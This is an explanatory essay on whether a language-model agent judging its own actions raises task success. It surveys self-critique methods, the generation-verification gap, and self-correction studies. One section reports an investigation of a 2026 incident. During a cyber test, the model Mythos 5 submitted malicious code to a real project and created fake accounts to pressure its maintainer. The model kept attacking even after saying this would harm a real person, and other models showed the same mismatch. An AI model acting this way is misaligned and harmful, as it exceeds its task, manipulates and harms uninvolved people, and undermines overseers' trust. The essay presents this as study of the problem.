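# Why a language model's judgement of its own actions does not guarantee better results

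## What it means for a model to judge its own actions

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to an environment, such as a web browser, a computer terminal or a simulated household. The model writes an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result as more text. Agents book tables, repair software and search the web, but they often fail, partly because one poor action can spoil the ones that follow. A popular remedy is to prompt the same model again to judge whether a proposed action is good. If it judges the action to be bad, the agent takes a different one.

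This kind of self-checking often raises the average quality of single actions, but no general theorem guarantees that it makes the agent complete more tasks.

### Booking a table

Suppose a user wants a table for four at a certain restaurant at 7 p.m. on 22 May. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built to make such bookings on the live reservations site OpenTable, where each took 13.9 steps on average. At each step, the agent reads the current page and produces one command, such as clicking, scrolling or typing.

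A language model samples its text, so it can issue different commands for the same page on different tries. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Here the model itself is the policy. The situation is all the information the agent has: the user's request, its own earlier actions, and what the site has shown it. A step is one action and the observation it produces. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt, which ends with or without a correct booking.

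When the model also judges its actions, the software samples three commands from it instead of one: click on the date menu, click on "Find a table" while the wrong date is still showing, or scroll down. Before the browser executes any of them, the software gives the model a new prompt containing the request, the page and the three commands, and the model chooses the one it judges most helpful. The browser executes that command, the software discards the other two, and the cycle starts again on the next page.

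A critic is anything that scores, ranks or comments on an action or a trajectory. In this example, the same model proposes the clicks and critiques them, and only the prompt differs between the two roles. The model is a self-critic because it judges its own actions using only what it already knows.

### Three forms of verdict, three uses

The simplest verdict is a number. In *LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), models searched a cave for gold while avoiding pits and a monster. A critic gave each proposed move a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its own suggestion replaced any move that scored below 0.7. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used whole numbers from 0 to 10 and rejected actions that scored 3 or less. Scoring each action separately is convenient, but a 7 for scrolling then has to mean the same as a 7 for clicking. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues,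 2026) points to this weakness of separate scores, since an action that looks reasonable on its own may still be worse than another available action.

A ranking avoids this problem by comparing proposals directly. The critic can see the whole list or two proposals at a time. For eight proposals, Kang and colleagues count one call to the model for the list and 28 calls for all the pairs. The single call takes less computation, but the model must rank all eight proposals in one response. In the agent built by Putta and colleagues, the critic also worked from a list. It chose the best action, the software removed that action, and the critic chose again from the rest until it had ranked them all.

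A model can also judge its actions in a written critique. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) prompts the model, as critic, to predict one possible future after its last action, then to answer yes or no on whether the action was optimal and, if it was not, to explain in a sentence how to improve it. A critique affects what happens next only by entering the text that the agent reads and shifting the probabilities of the agent's next actions, so a correct critique can go unused and a mistaken one can steer the agent away from a good action. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a critic instructed to advise without calling tools or writing out a complete plan, which leaves the agent to turn the advice into an action. Many systems combine forms of judgement. For example, the critic in Gao and colleagues' system returns both a number and a paragraph.

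The booking example shows the most direct use of a verdict, which is to choose among proposed actions before the agent takes any of them. A verdict can also be used after the agent acts. If the critic rejects the action, the software returns the environment to its earlier state, and the agent retries the step with the critique in its input. This requires that the action can be undone, which is easy for a search query but may not be for a submitted reservation.

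The third use is training. Putta and colleagues paired a better action with a worse one from the same page, based partly on the critic's rankings and partly on how the attempts turned out, and trained the model to favour the better one. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the model writes a short assessment of its progress before every action, and the assessment later serves as a reward in training. A wrong judgement can do more harm in training than when the agent is choosing an action, because it can change how the agent behaves on every later task instead of affecting a single attempt.

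### Internal knowledge and outside evidence

The booking agent's self-critic reads the same request and page that the agent has just read, so it has no new evidence. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback by its source. Internal feedback comes from the model's own knowledge, while external feedback comes from people, other models, tools or other sources. An agent that writes programs might get external feedback from a test run, and the booking agent might get it from a tool that reads the reservation back from the restaurant's system. The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) uses external feedback. It is prompted to check the live state of an app with tools before judging, without changing anything.

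Gains credited to a model's judgement can come from somewhere else. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, revise its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the answer key decided whether to stop revising, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision when the model had to decide for itself. Later models do better unaided. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them and found gains without outside feedback, especially on logic puzzles where the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. A model's internal knowledge is therefore sometimes enough to catch a mistake, though how often depends on the task.

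Some critics have partial outside evidence. Where the environment allows rewinding, Gao and colleagues show their critic the observation that followed the action before asking for a score. This observation is outside evidence of the action's immediate effect, but it doesn't show whether the whole task will succeed. From here on, "self-critic" is used strictly to mean the same model as the agent, with no test, tool or outcome to check against.

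### Measuring a step

What would it mean for the critic to be right about a click? The useful standard is the chance of finishing the task. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, take three definitions from the textbook theory of reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. If success counts as 1, failure as 0 and later success counts as much as earlier success, the definitions come down to probabilities:

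- The action value Q(s,a) is the chance of final success if the agent takes action a in situation s and the policy continues as before.
- The state value V(s) is the chance of success from situation s under the policy, before the agent has picked an action. It is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action: V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), summed over all actions a.
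- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in that situation.

Some invented numbers for the restaurant page:

| Action | Probability under the policy | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the date menu | 0.5 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| Click on "Find a table" with the wrong date | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| Scroll down | 0.2 | 0.70 | +0.04 |

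The state value is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.66. The three advantages, weighted by the same probabilities, always add up to zero because V is the weighted average of the action values. A critic therefore improves steps on average when the actions the agent ends up taking have an average advantage above zero. On this page, a critic that always picks the date menu achieves +0.14, while one that gives high scores to decisive-looking clicks might pick "Find a table" and get −0.26.

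Step quality here means this true advantage, not the score a critic assigns. It can't be observed directly, so researchers have to estimate it by running the policy many times from the same point and counting the successes.

How much a step helps also differs from whether it looks correct. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observe that a model working on a mathematical problem may restate the question, which is correct but gets it no closer to the answer, or may need to take a wrong step before finding the right one. They also show why the advantage is a better measure of a step than Q. In one of their examples, a step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Q ranks the harmful step higher because Q includes the chance of success from the starting position.

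Q is defined for the case where the original policy makes all the remaining choices. An agent that uses a critic at every step follows a different policy, and it may reach pages that the original agent would rarely have seen.

### The argument for trusting a self-critic

Researchers seldom write out in full the case for letting a model overrule its own actions. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A model can judge an action better than it can choose one.
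2. So its verdicts on its own proposals are right often enough.
3. So replacing the actions it rejects raises the average quality of steps.
4. So the agent succeeds more often.

*SELU* (2024), which trains agents that work from images, supports the opening premise. It cites earlier research for the view that a language model is better at telling good outputs from bad ones than at generating good ones, and reports that its own critic always did better than its actor. But Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right answer in the first place. One possible reply is that recognising a good click among three is easier than coming up with it. It is much less clear whether that holds for actions whose effects show up ten steps later.

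The second premise requires more than the first. The model must judge actions better than it can choose them, and do so often enough to help. A model could judge slightly better than it chooses and still fall short. The threshold depends on how good the proposed actions already were, because a critic can wrongly reject more good actions when most of the proposals are sound. The third premise concerns the replacement, since rejecting a weak action helps only if the next one has a higher action value. The next one usually comes from the same model. The last step of the argument goes from an average over steps to the outcome of whole trajectories, but success in a long task can depend on one or two steps out of fifty.

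Gao and colleagues come close to accepting the third premise but do not accept the fourth. In discussing their method's limits, they write that using the model's internal knowledge can improve step quality on average but "lacks theoretical guarantees and may lead to failures". They suggest that hierarchical critics (critics arranged in levels) may help.

### What a guarantee would say

A guarantee here means that, on every task meeting stated conditions, the agent is at least as likely to succeed with the critic as without it. Single attempts can still fail. A change of policy that does not lower the expected success rate is called a policy improvement.

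In the classical example, which Bhandari and colleagues restate and prove, a new policy always takes the action with the highest action value (Q) under the old policy. The new policy's state value is then at least as high as the old policy's in every state. This theorem requires the true action values, but a model that judges its own actions has only its own estimates of them.

A better average on a benchmark does not guarantee a better result in every case. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both planner and critic, Li and colleagues saw the share of successful cave searches rise from 44.00% to 50.67%, or from 66 to 76 of 150 runs. That difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it is an average over six kinds of cave, and the critic could have helped in five and hurt in the sixth. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), on critics in the automated search for machine-learning models,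 reports this pattern for its safeguards, which reduced the average loss but did not ensure that the search did as well on every dataset as it would have without a critic.

Bhandari and colleagues report an example of this, although their critic was a different and stronger model than the agent rather than the agent itself. With eight proposals per step, the critic helped to raise the agent's pass rate on a set of terminal tasks from 47.5% to 55.2%. On one task, which was to merge user records from three sources, the agent passed all four times without the critic. In an attempt with the critic, five of the eight proposed scripts used the labels that the task required but did not run straight away. The critic preferred a script that ran at once but had the wrong labels, later accepted the agent's own check of the result, and the attempt failed. One failure is weak evidence that the critic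 lowered the success rate on this task, but the higher overall pass rate does not rule that out.

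## Is judging an action easier than choosing one?

The argument for trusting a self-critic assumes that a model can judge an action better than it can choose one. This seems strange at first, because the self-critic has no information that the agent lacks. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that a model working only on its own output cannot create information it did not already hold. If a self-critic helps, it must draw on something in the model that the agent was failing to use.

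### How a model can gain without new information

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) suggest what that something might be. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested GPT-3.5.) They start from the observation that a model needs little computation to score a given answer but may need a great deal to find the answer with the highest score.

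A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has two tokens. As the first token, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. The most likely second token has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. The most likely answer starting with A then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the most likely one starting with B has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with A, so it never reaches the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Finding that answer requires more search but no outside information.

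Huang and colleagues show that finding a model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method can do it efficiently every time when answers are long. They also prove that the difficulty disappears when a single answer has more than half of the probability, because picking the likeliest token at each point then always leads to that answer. This kind of self-judgement can therefore help most when the model's probability is spread thinly over many answers.

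They call the remedy sharpening. It needs a self-reward, written r(y|x), which measures how certain the model is of answer y to prompt x and draws on nothing outside the model. A verdict that software obtains by prompting the model as a judge would count. For their proofs they use something simpler, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Sharpening is any process that moves probability toward answers with a higher self-reward. One of their two training methods samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and trains the model on it. The other uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model π, and its ideal result is

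π′(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(r(y|x)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With the log-probability as the self-reward and β = 1, this formula squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Applied to the restaurant page, the formula turns the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The date menu becomes more likely, and the average action value rises from 0.66 to 0.69. Now suppose the model had instead given 0.5 to "Find a table" and 0.3 to the date menu. The same squaring would lower the average action value from 0.58 to 0.53. Judged only by how much probability it moves to the model's most likely action, sharpening works equally well in both cases.

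Sampling can only find an answer that the model produces, so the number of samples needed depends on coverage. Huang and colleagues measure this as the average over prompts of 1/π(y\*|x), where y\* is the model's most probable answer. If y\* has a one-in-twenty chance on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. In the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some classes of model, any method that works by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. They also prove that training on the best of many samples comes close to that limit, provided that the trained model is flexible enough to reproduce the selected answers. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can work with less coverage, but only under further assumptions.

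When these conditions hold, the trained model puts nearly all of its probability on y\*, the model's own highest-scoring answer, for nearly all prompts. That this answer is correct is an assumption, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge: "it is unclear a-priori whether there are self-rewards related to task performance". To support it, they drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks, and found that keeping the most probable answer often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. On competition mathematics, the correct answers of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, tended to have higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

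These proofs don't directly apply to an agent, for two reasons. Its critic usually gives a prompted verdict, and Huang and colleagues don't prove that using such verdicts works. The proofs also cover a single answer to a fixed prompt, while each click by the booking agent changes the page it has to deal with next.

### Measuring the gain

A measure that includes the truth appeared in the same month, December 2024. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as

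gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that judges them, and J(f) is the average true quality of f's answers. The model f[w] is f with the probability of each answer multiplied by a weight w that depends on g's score, then rescaled. A common choice gives weight 1 to answers that score above some threshold and discards the others by giving them weight 0. For a self-critic, f and g are the same model.

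Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a puzzle and gets 40 right. Acting as critic, it accepts 32 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it accepts, 64% are right, up from 40% of all attempts, so the gap is 24 percentage points. A critic that accepted three-quarters of both the right and the wrong answers would keep 30 right and 45 wrong. Accuracy would stay at 40%, and the gap would be zero. A critic that accepted 20 right answers and 45 wrong ones would lower accuracy to 31%.

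This kind of filtering can improve results even when judging an action is not easier than choosing one. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 attempts right, and its critic accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, as before. The critic keeps 72 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 96%, even though only 79 of its 100 verdicts are correct. Filtering raises accuracy whenever right answers pass more often than wrong ones, as long as a fresh draw from the same model replaces each rejected answer. The same guarantee doesn't apply when the model revises its answers in response to the critic, because it may rewrite a good answer as a bad one.

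The 90% example is also probably optimistic, because a good model's mistakes are harder to spot. Song and colleagues note that if a model is right 99% of the time, its gap cannot exceed one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. They therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In the first example above, the gain is 24 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is 0.4.

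They name three conditions for a model to improve itself in this way:

- The answers must vary in quality. A model that always gives the same answer leaves its critic nothing to choose between.
- The judgement must be informative, which is what a positive gap measures.
- Training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. The improvement after training is at least the gap minus whatever quality is lost in the copying.

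An agent that uses its critic only to choose the next action skips the training, so its results depend only on how varied the proposed actions are and how well the critic judges them.

### How the gap varied

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from several families of openly available models and had the models judge every answer. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every way of asking for a verdict, even though they got a fair number of answers right. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in their initial training, but the absolute gap did not.

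The differences between tasks were larger. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2, a family of models from Alibaba, on trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the trivia gap comes from the better of two threshold settings.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
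| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, since checking means looking for repeated numbers. Yet the two smaller models gained almost nothing from checking, while the largest nearly tripled its accuracy. A particular model may be unable to check answers even when checking is easy in theory. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw many worked examples of checking in mathematics during training, but very few for Sudoku. If that is right, how well a model judges depends on its practice at judging that kind of problem, and a gap between judging and solving on one task may not hold on another.

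When Song and colleagues mixed generators and judges of different sizes, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. When a model judges itself, both change together, so a better model doesn't automatically gain more from self-judgement. Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of judging and retraining. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for large and small models, and the answers became less varied. Rare correct answers seem to have dropped out because the model could not recognise them. This is what one would expect if self-judgement uses knowledge the model already has but can't add to it.

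The models in these experiments are now two years old, so we can infer little about current systems from the model size at which a gap appeared in 2024. The finding that the gap depends on the task has held up better, and the 2026 tests by Stav and colleagues show it again. Researchers have since also studied what causes the gap, and the cause depends on what the model is judging.

### A case where checking is easier

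A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that each point appears once and that a link joins each point to the next. But no known method quickly finds a route in every network that has one, and no such method can exist unless P = NP, the unproved and widely doubted claim that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

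Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used this problem to test judging and producing separately in one model. They gave Pythia-1B, a small research model, pairs of routes through the same network, one a valid cycle and one not, and trained it to score the valid one higher. The score was the logarithm of the factor by which training had changed the model's probability of producing the route. On networks it had not seen in training, the model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. When asked to produce a cycle itself, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks in its training set.

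A model's own probabilities can identify a correct route that the model almost never writes, because the score depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises the probability of a valid route from one in a billion to three in a billion and leaves the probabilities of invalid routes unchanged, the valid route scores higher than every invalid one but still almost never appears. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a model can separate all correct answers from all incorrect ones even if its chance of producing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor.

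This result clearly shows that a model can be better at judging actions than at choosing them. It is weaker support for self-criticism, because the model learned to check from labelled examples, and a self-critic gets no labels for its current task. A more basic problem is that a critic choosing among the model's own proposals would gain nothing here, however accurate it was, because none of the proposals would be a valid cycle. The gap in Song and colleagues' sense would be zero. A large difference between the two abilities can mean that the agent produces no good proposals for a critic to choose from.

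### A case where it may not be

A model can check a route using only the route and the network, but to check a fact it has to recall the fact. If it doesn't know which year a treaty was signed, reading the guess "1648" doesn't help it much. Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia for this reason, and their figures fit that explanation.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish the factual gap, where a model recognises a fact it can't recall, from the computational gap, where checking a solution is easier than finding one, as with Hamiltonian cycles, and the aesthetic gap, where a model prefers writing that is better than its own. To study the factual gap, they invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight openly available models on ten paraphrases of each. All the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it,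 but the gap usually closed with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

So a model can sometimes recognise a fact that it has seen too rarely to recall. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, recent models from OpenAI and Google. They compared two decades of stock index closing prices (plentiful web coverage), basketball scores (moderate) and winning lottery numbers (sparse). The models could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little coverage, could recognise but not recall those with somewhat more, and could do both for those with plenty.

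This probably doesn't contradict the trivia result, because the two groups measured different things. In most of their tests, Davidson and colleagues offered the model either the true answer or a wrong one that they had supplied. Song and colleagues had the model judge its own answers. A model that critiques its own work should find wrong answers harder to reject than if someone else had supplied them, because it already finds the answers it has just produced plausible.

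The models also misjudged facts that had been updated. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models switched to giving the new answer, but as judges they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now false. Similarly, if a website moved its buttons, an agent might propose the right click but, when judging its own actions, also approve a click on the old location.

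### Which of the two is an action like?

Some bad actions are like an invalid cycle because the evidence against them is already on the page. If the user asked for 22 May and the page shows 23 May, a critic can compare the two dates and reject "Find a table". Much of the appeal of self-critics comes from examples like this, where it is reasonable to assume that judging an action is easier than choosing one.

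Most actions are harder to judge, because the model has to predict what will happen next. It may need to know whether the date menu will open a calendar or reset the number of guests, or whether the site holds a table while the user fills in the form. Neither the proposed click nor the page contains the answer, so the model has to guess unless it has learned from its training how such sites behave. In this respect judging an action resembles recalling a fact, and the findings of Davidson and colleagues suggest that the critic's usefulness depends on how well the model knows the site. On familiar kinds of site, the agent may already choose well, which leaves little for the critic to add. On sites it partly knows, it may recognise a good action that it would not have proposed first. In an environment that is new to it, it may be unable to do either. No experiment described here tests this analogy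 directly, but if it holds, the self-critic is weakest in unfamiliar environments, where the agent most needs help.

Judging an action is difficult in a way that judging a fact is not, because an exact judgement of the action's value, Q(s,a), has to account for every later page and choice. To choose a click, the model only has to write one. Judging an action can therefore be harder than choosing one. Most chess players can think of a sensible move in a few seconds, but very few can say whether it wins. Unlike a Hamiltonian cycle, a good opening move does not come with its own proof that it is correct.

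The self-critic rarely needs an action's exact value, which makes its task easier. To choose among three commands, it only has to rank them correctly, and a large difference in their chances of success may be obvious even when the chances themselves are not. Experiments would have to show how often a rough ranking is good enough.

*SELU* reports that its critic always did better than its actor, but the critic only judged finished attempts. The actor had to carry out household tasks in a simulated home, such as opening a cabinet, in at most ten steps. The critic looked at the last image of the attempt and answered whether the cabinet was open. Recognising an outcome in this way is a different and easier task than predicting one. Even so, the critic could get the answer wrong at first and correct itself only when the software asked specifically about the state of the cabinet. The result supports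 using a model to sort finished attempts for training, but gives much less support to using a critic to approve a step before anyone has seen what the step does.

### When the judgement is sound and the action ignores it

So far the question has been whether a model can judge well. A security incident in 2026 raised the separate question of whether a model acts on the judgements it can make.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond its target. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm followed. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer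 as a simulated character in the exercise.

In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could have known better. They took the progress summary the model was working from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs, they let the model continue its task from the edited summary, with a simulator standing in for the internet. In others, they gave it the same edited summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

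After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section that explicitly prohibited attacking, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models compared frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

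The size of the mismatch depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear mismatch in just three models. The runs were simulated and all came from cybersecurity, so they don't show how common the pattern is elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception among the seven, may have held back partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested. The models were also judging whether an attack was permissible, while the booking critic judged whether an action would get the task done, and a model can be good at one of these judgements and bad at the other.

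The finding is partly encouraging for a self-critic. The model showed better judgement when a separate prompt asked the question plainly than it did while working on the task, and the booking agent's critic also uses a separate prompt. In a large share of the runs in which models attacked, their written reasoning never mentioned possible harm, so simply asking about it may help.

But the model has to get the separate prompt before the task has biased its judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated the further it got into the task, although the evidence did not support this. Its reasons were often invalid, and the invalid ones all favoured continuing. For example, it commonly took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. A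 critic that reads the agent's whole history may adopt the same invalid reasons. A correct verdict also has to be able to stop the action. A written critique can't do this, but the critic in the booking example can, because the browser receives only the command that the critic picked.

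## How a model misjudges its own actions

The second premise of the argument for trusting a self-critic is that its verdicts are right often enough, but evidence from 2023 suggested that they weren't. Huang and colleagues had four models answer questions, review their answers, and then answer again using the reviews. After two rounds, every model had lost accuracy on every set of questions it tried. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

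GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" gives two reasons, besides the use of an answer key, why earlier papers had reported gains. Some had given self-correction more computation than the method they compared it with. With nine responses each, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy, but a majority vote among separate answers reached 88.2%. In another case, the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. The model had to write sentences using every item on a list, and self-correction raised its score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the first prompt included the full instructions,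 the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that self-correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback or large-scale training in correcting itself.

### The debate since 2025

Later results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, using about 100 questions from each of seven collections. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer without outside help. Averaged over the models, this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 86.46% to 91.74%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.56% to 40.69%. Reflexion, a method designed to use external tools, lowered accuracy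 on five of six collections when run without them.

These gains are hard to interpret. On the grade-school problems, the model scored 91.96% when asked to reason step by step in a single attempt, so the criticism may have added nothing beyond extra reasoning. The starting score on GPQA is also suspiciously low, since its questions normally have four options and guessing would then score 25%. Part of the improvement may come from fixing badly formed answers.

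*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models notice a mistake while they are still writing. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error in it, and the first model continued as though it had written the whole text. In one problem, the planted error changed a worker's overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5. Llama 3.3 finished the calculation with 1.5, then noticed that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the mistake.

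DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved 89.3% of the grade-school problems after a planted error, compared with 96.4% without one. Llama 3.3 dropped from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the two smallest models dropped to around 10%. Many of the planted errors contradicted the wording of the problem, so rereading it was enough to expose them. Silver and colleagues warn that the errors a model makes on its own may be harder to catch.

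The 2026 tests by Stav and colleagues show most clearly that self-correction works better when answers are easy to check. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. A second look removed about 66% of the models' errors on average, and no model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. On the harder reasoning and knowledge questions, models spoiled up to 13.25% of their answers. Within one large collection of reasoning tasks, self-correction tended to help more when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match).

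Many models can now correct their own reasoning, especially when the problem itself contains the evidence against a wrong answer. The 2023 finding that a second look can also lower accuracy still holds. It is a weaker claim than saying that models can't correct their own reasoning, but it is more important.

### How accurately current models judge a single action

Nearly all of this evidence is about answers to questions, while an agent's critic judges actions. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the strongest models of late 2026 judge actions. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled robots by writing numerical commands, and with each command it stated the movement's purpose. A critic received the task, the stated purpose and camera images from before and after the movement. It then judged whether the action had succeeded and, if not, what had gone wrong. Du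 and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels for 400 actions.

| Critic | Correct on success or failure (%) | Kappa | Correct on type of failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.25 | 0.497 | 80.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.25 | 0.523 | 72.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.50 | 0.434 | 60.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.75 | 0.223 | 32.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the stated intent | 25.25 | 0.102 | 25.00 |

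Because 66% of the actions had failed, a critic that always answered "failed" would have been right that often. Kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The best critics scored about halfway between the two.

The human labels weren't perfect either. When the annotators rechecked the cases where their labels differed from GPT-6 Astra's, they accepted the model's label in most of them, which brought agreement above 90%. But they rechecked only those cases, so the review could only raise the figure.

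Even 79% is probably too optimistic for the self-critic in the booking example. The robot critic judged each action after seeing its result, but the booking critic has to predict the result. The robot critic also judged whether a movement did what the agent intended, which is easier than judging how much the movement raised the chance of completing the task. For example, a grasp can succeed as the agent intended and still be a bad step because the agent chose the wrong object.

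Accuracy alone also can't show whether verdicts are right often enough, because two critics with the same accuracy can make different mistakes that need different remedies.

### Overlooking an error because it is the model's own

A model may miss an error in its own writing that it can recognise elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. He tested for it by putting the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why it misses the error in its own reply.

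The size of the blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of right answers falls when the error is its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui tested 14 open models not trained to reason at length, on tasks ranging from trivial arithmetic to multi-step mathematics, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%.

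Silver and colleagues, who also planted errors in a model's own writing, found the same kind of result encouraging. This is mainly because they were interested in how often a model recovers at all, while Tsui was interested in how much more often it would recover if the error were someone else's.

The blind spot seems to come from training. Ordinary collections of example conversations contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. In most of those that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words, and reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

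Changing the apparent author alone does not lead models to catch most of their natural mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share.

The booking agent's critic receives the proposed clicks in a new prompt, so it should avoid much of the blind spot. An agent that acts and assesses its progress in the same stretch of text is more prone to it. But a new prompt doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, and the results for natural errors suggest that missing knowledge is the larger problem.

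### Finding that something is wrong, but not where or how to fix it

A model can recognise that an attempt has failed and still be unable to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three abilities: detection (noticing an error), location (finding the step where it occurred) and correction (producing a right answer). A critic checking a booking search might detect that the search is going wrong but attribute the error to the number of guests when the problem is the date. It might also identify the date correctly but suggest clicking a button that doesn't change it.

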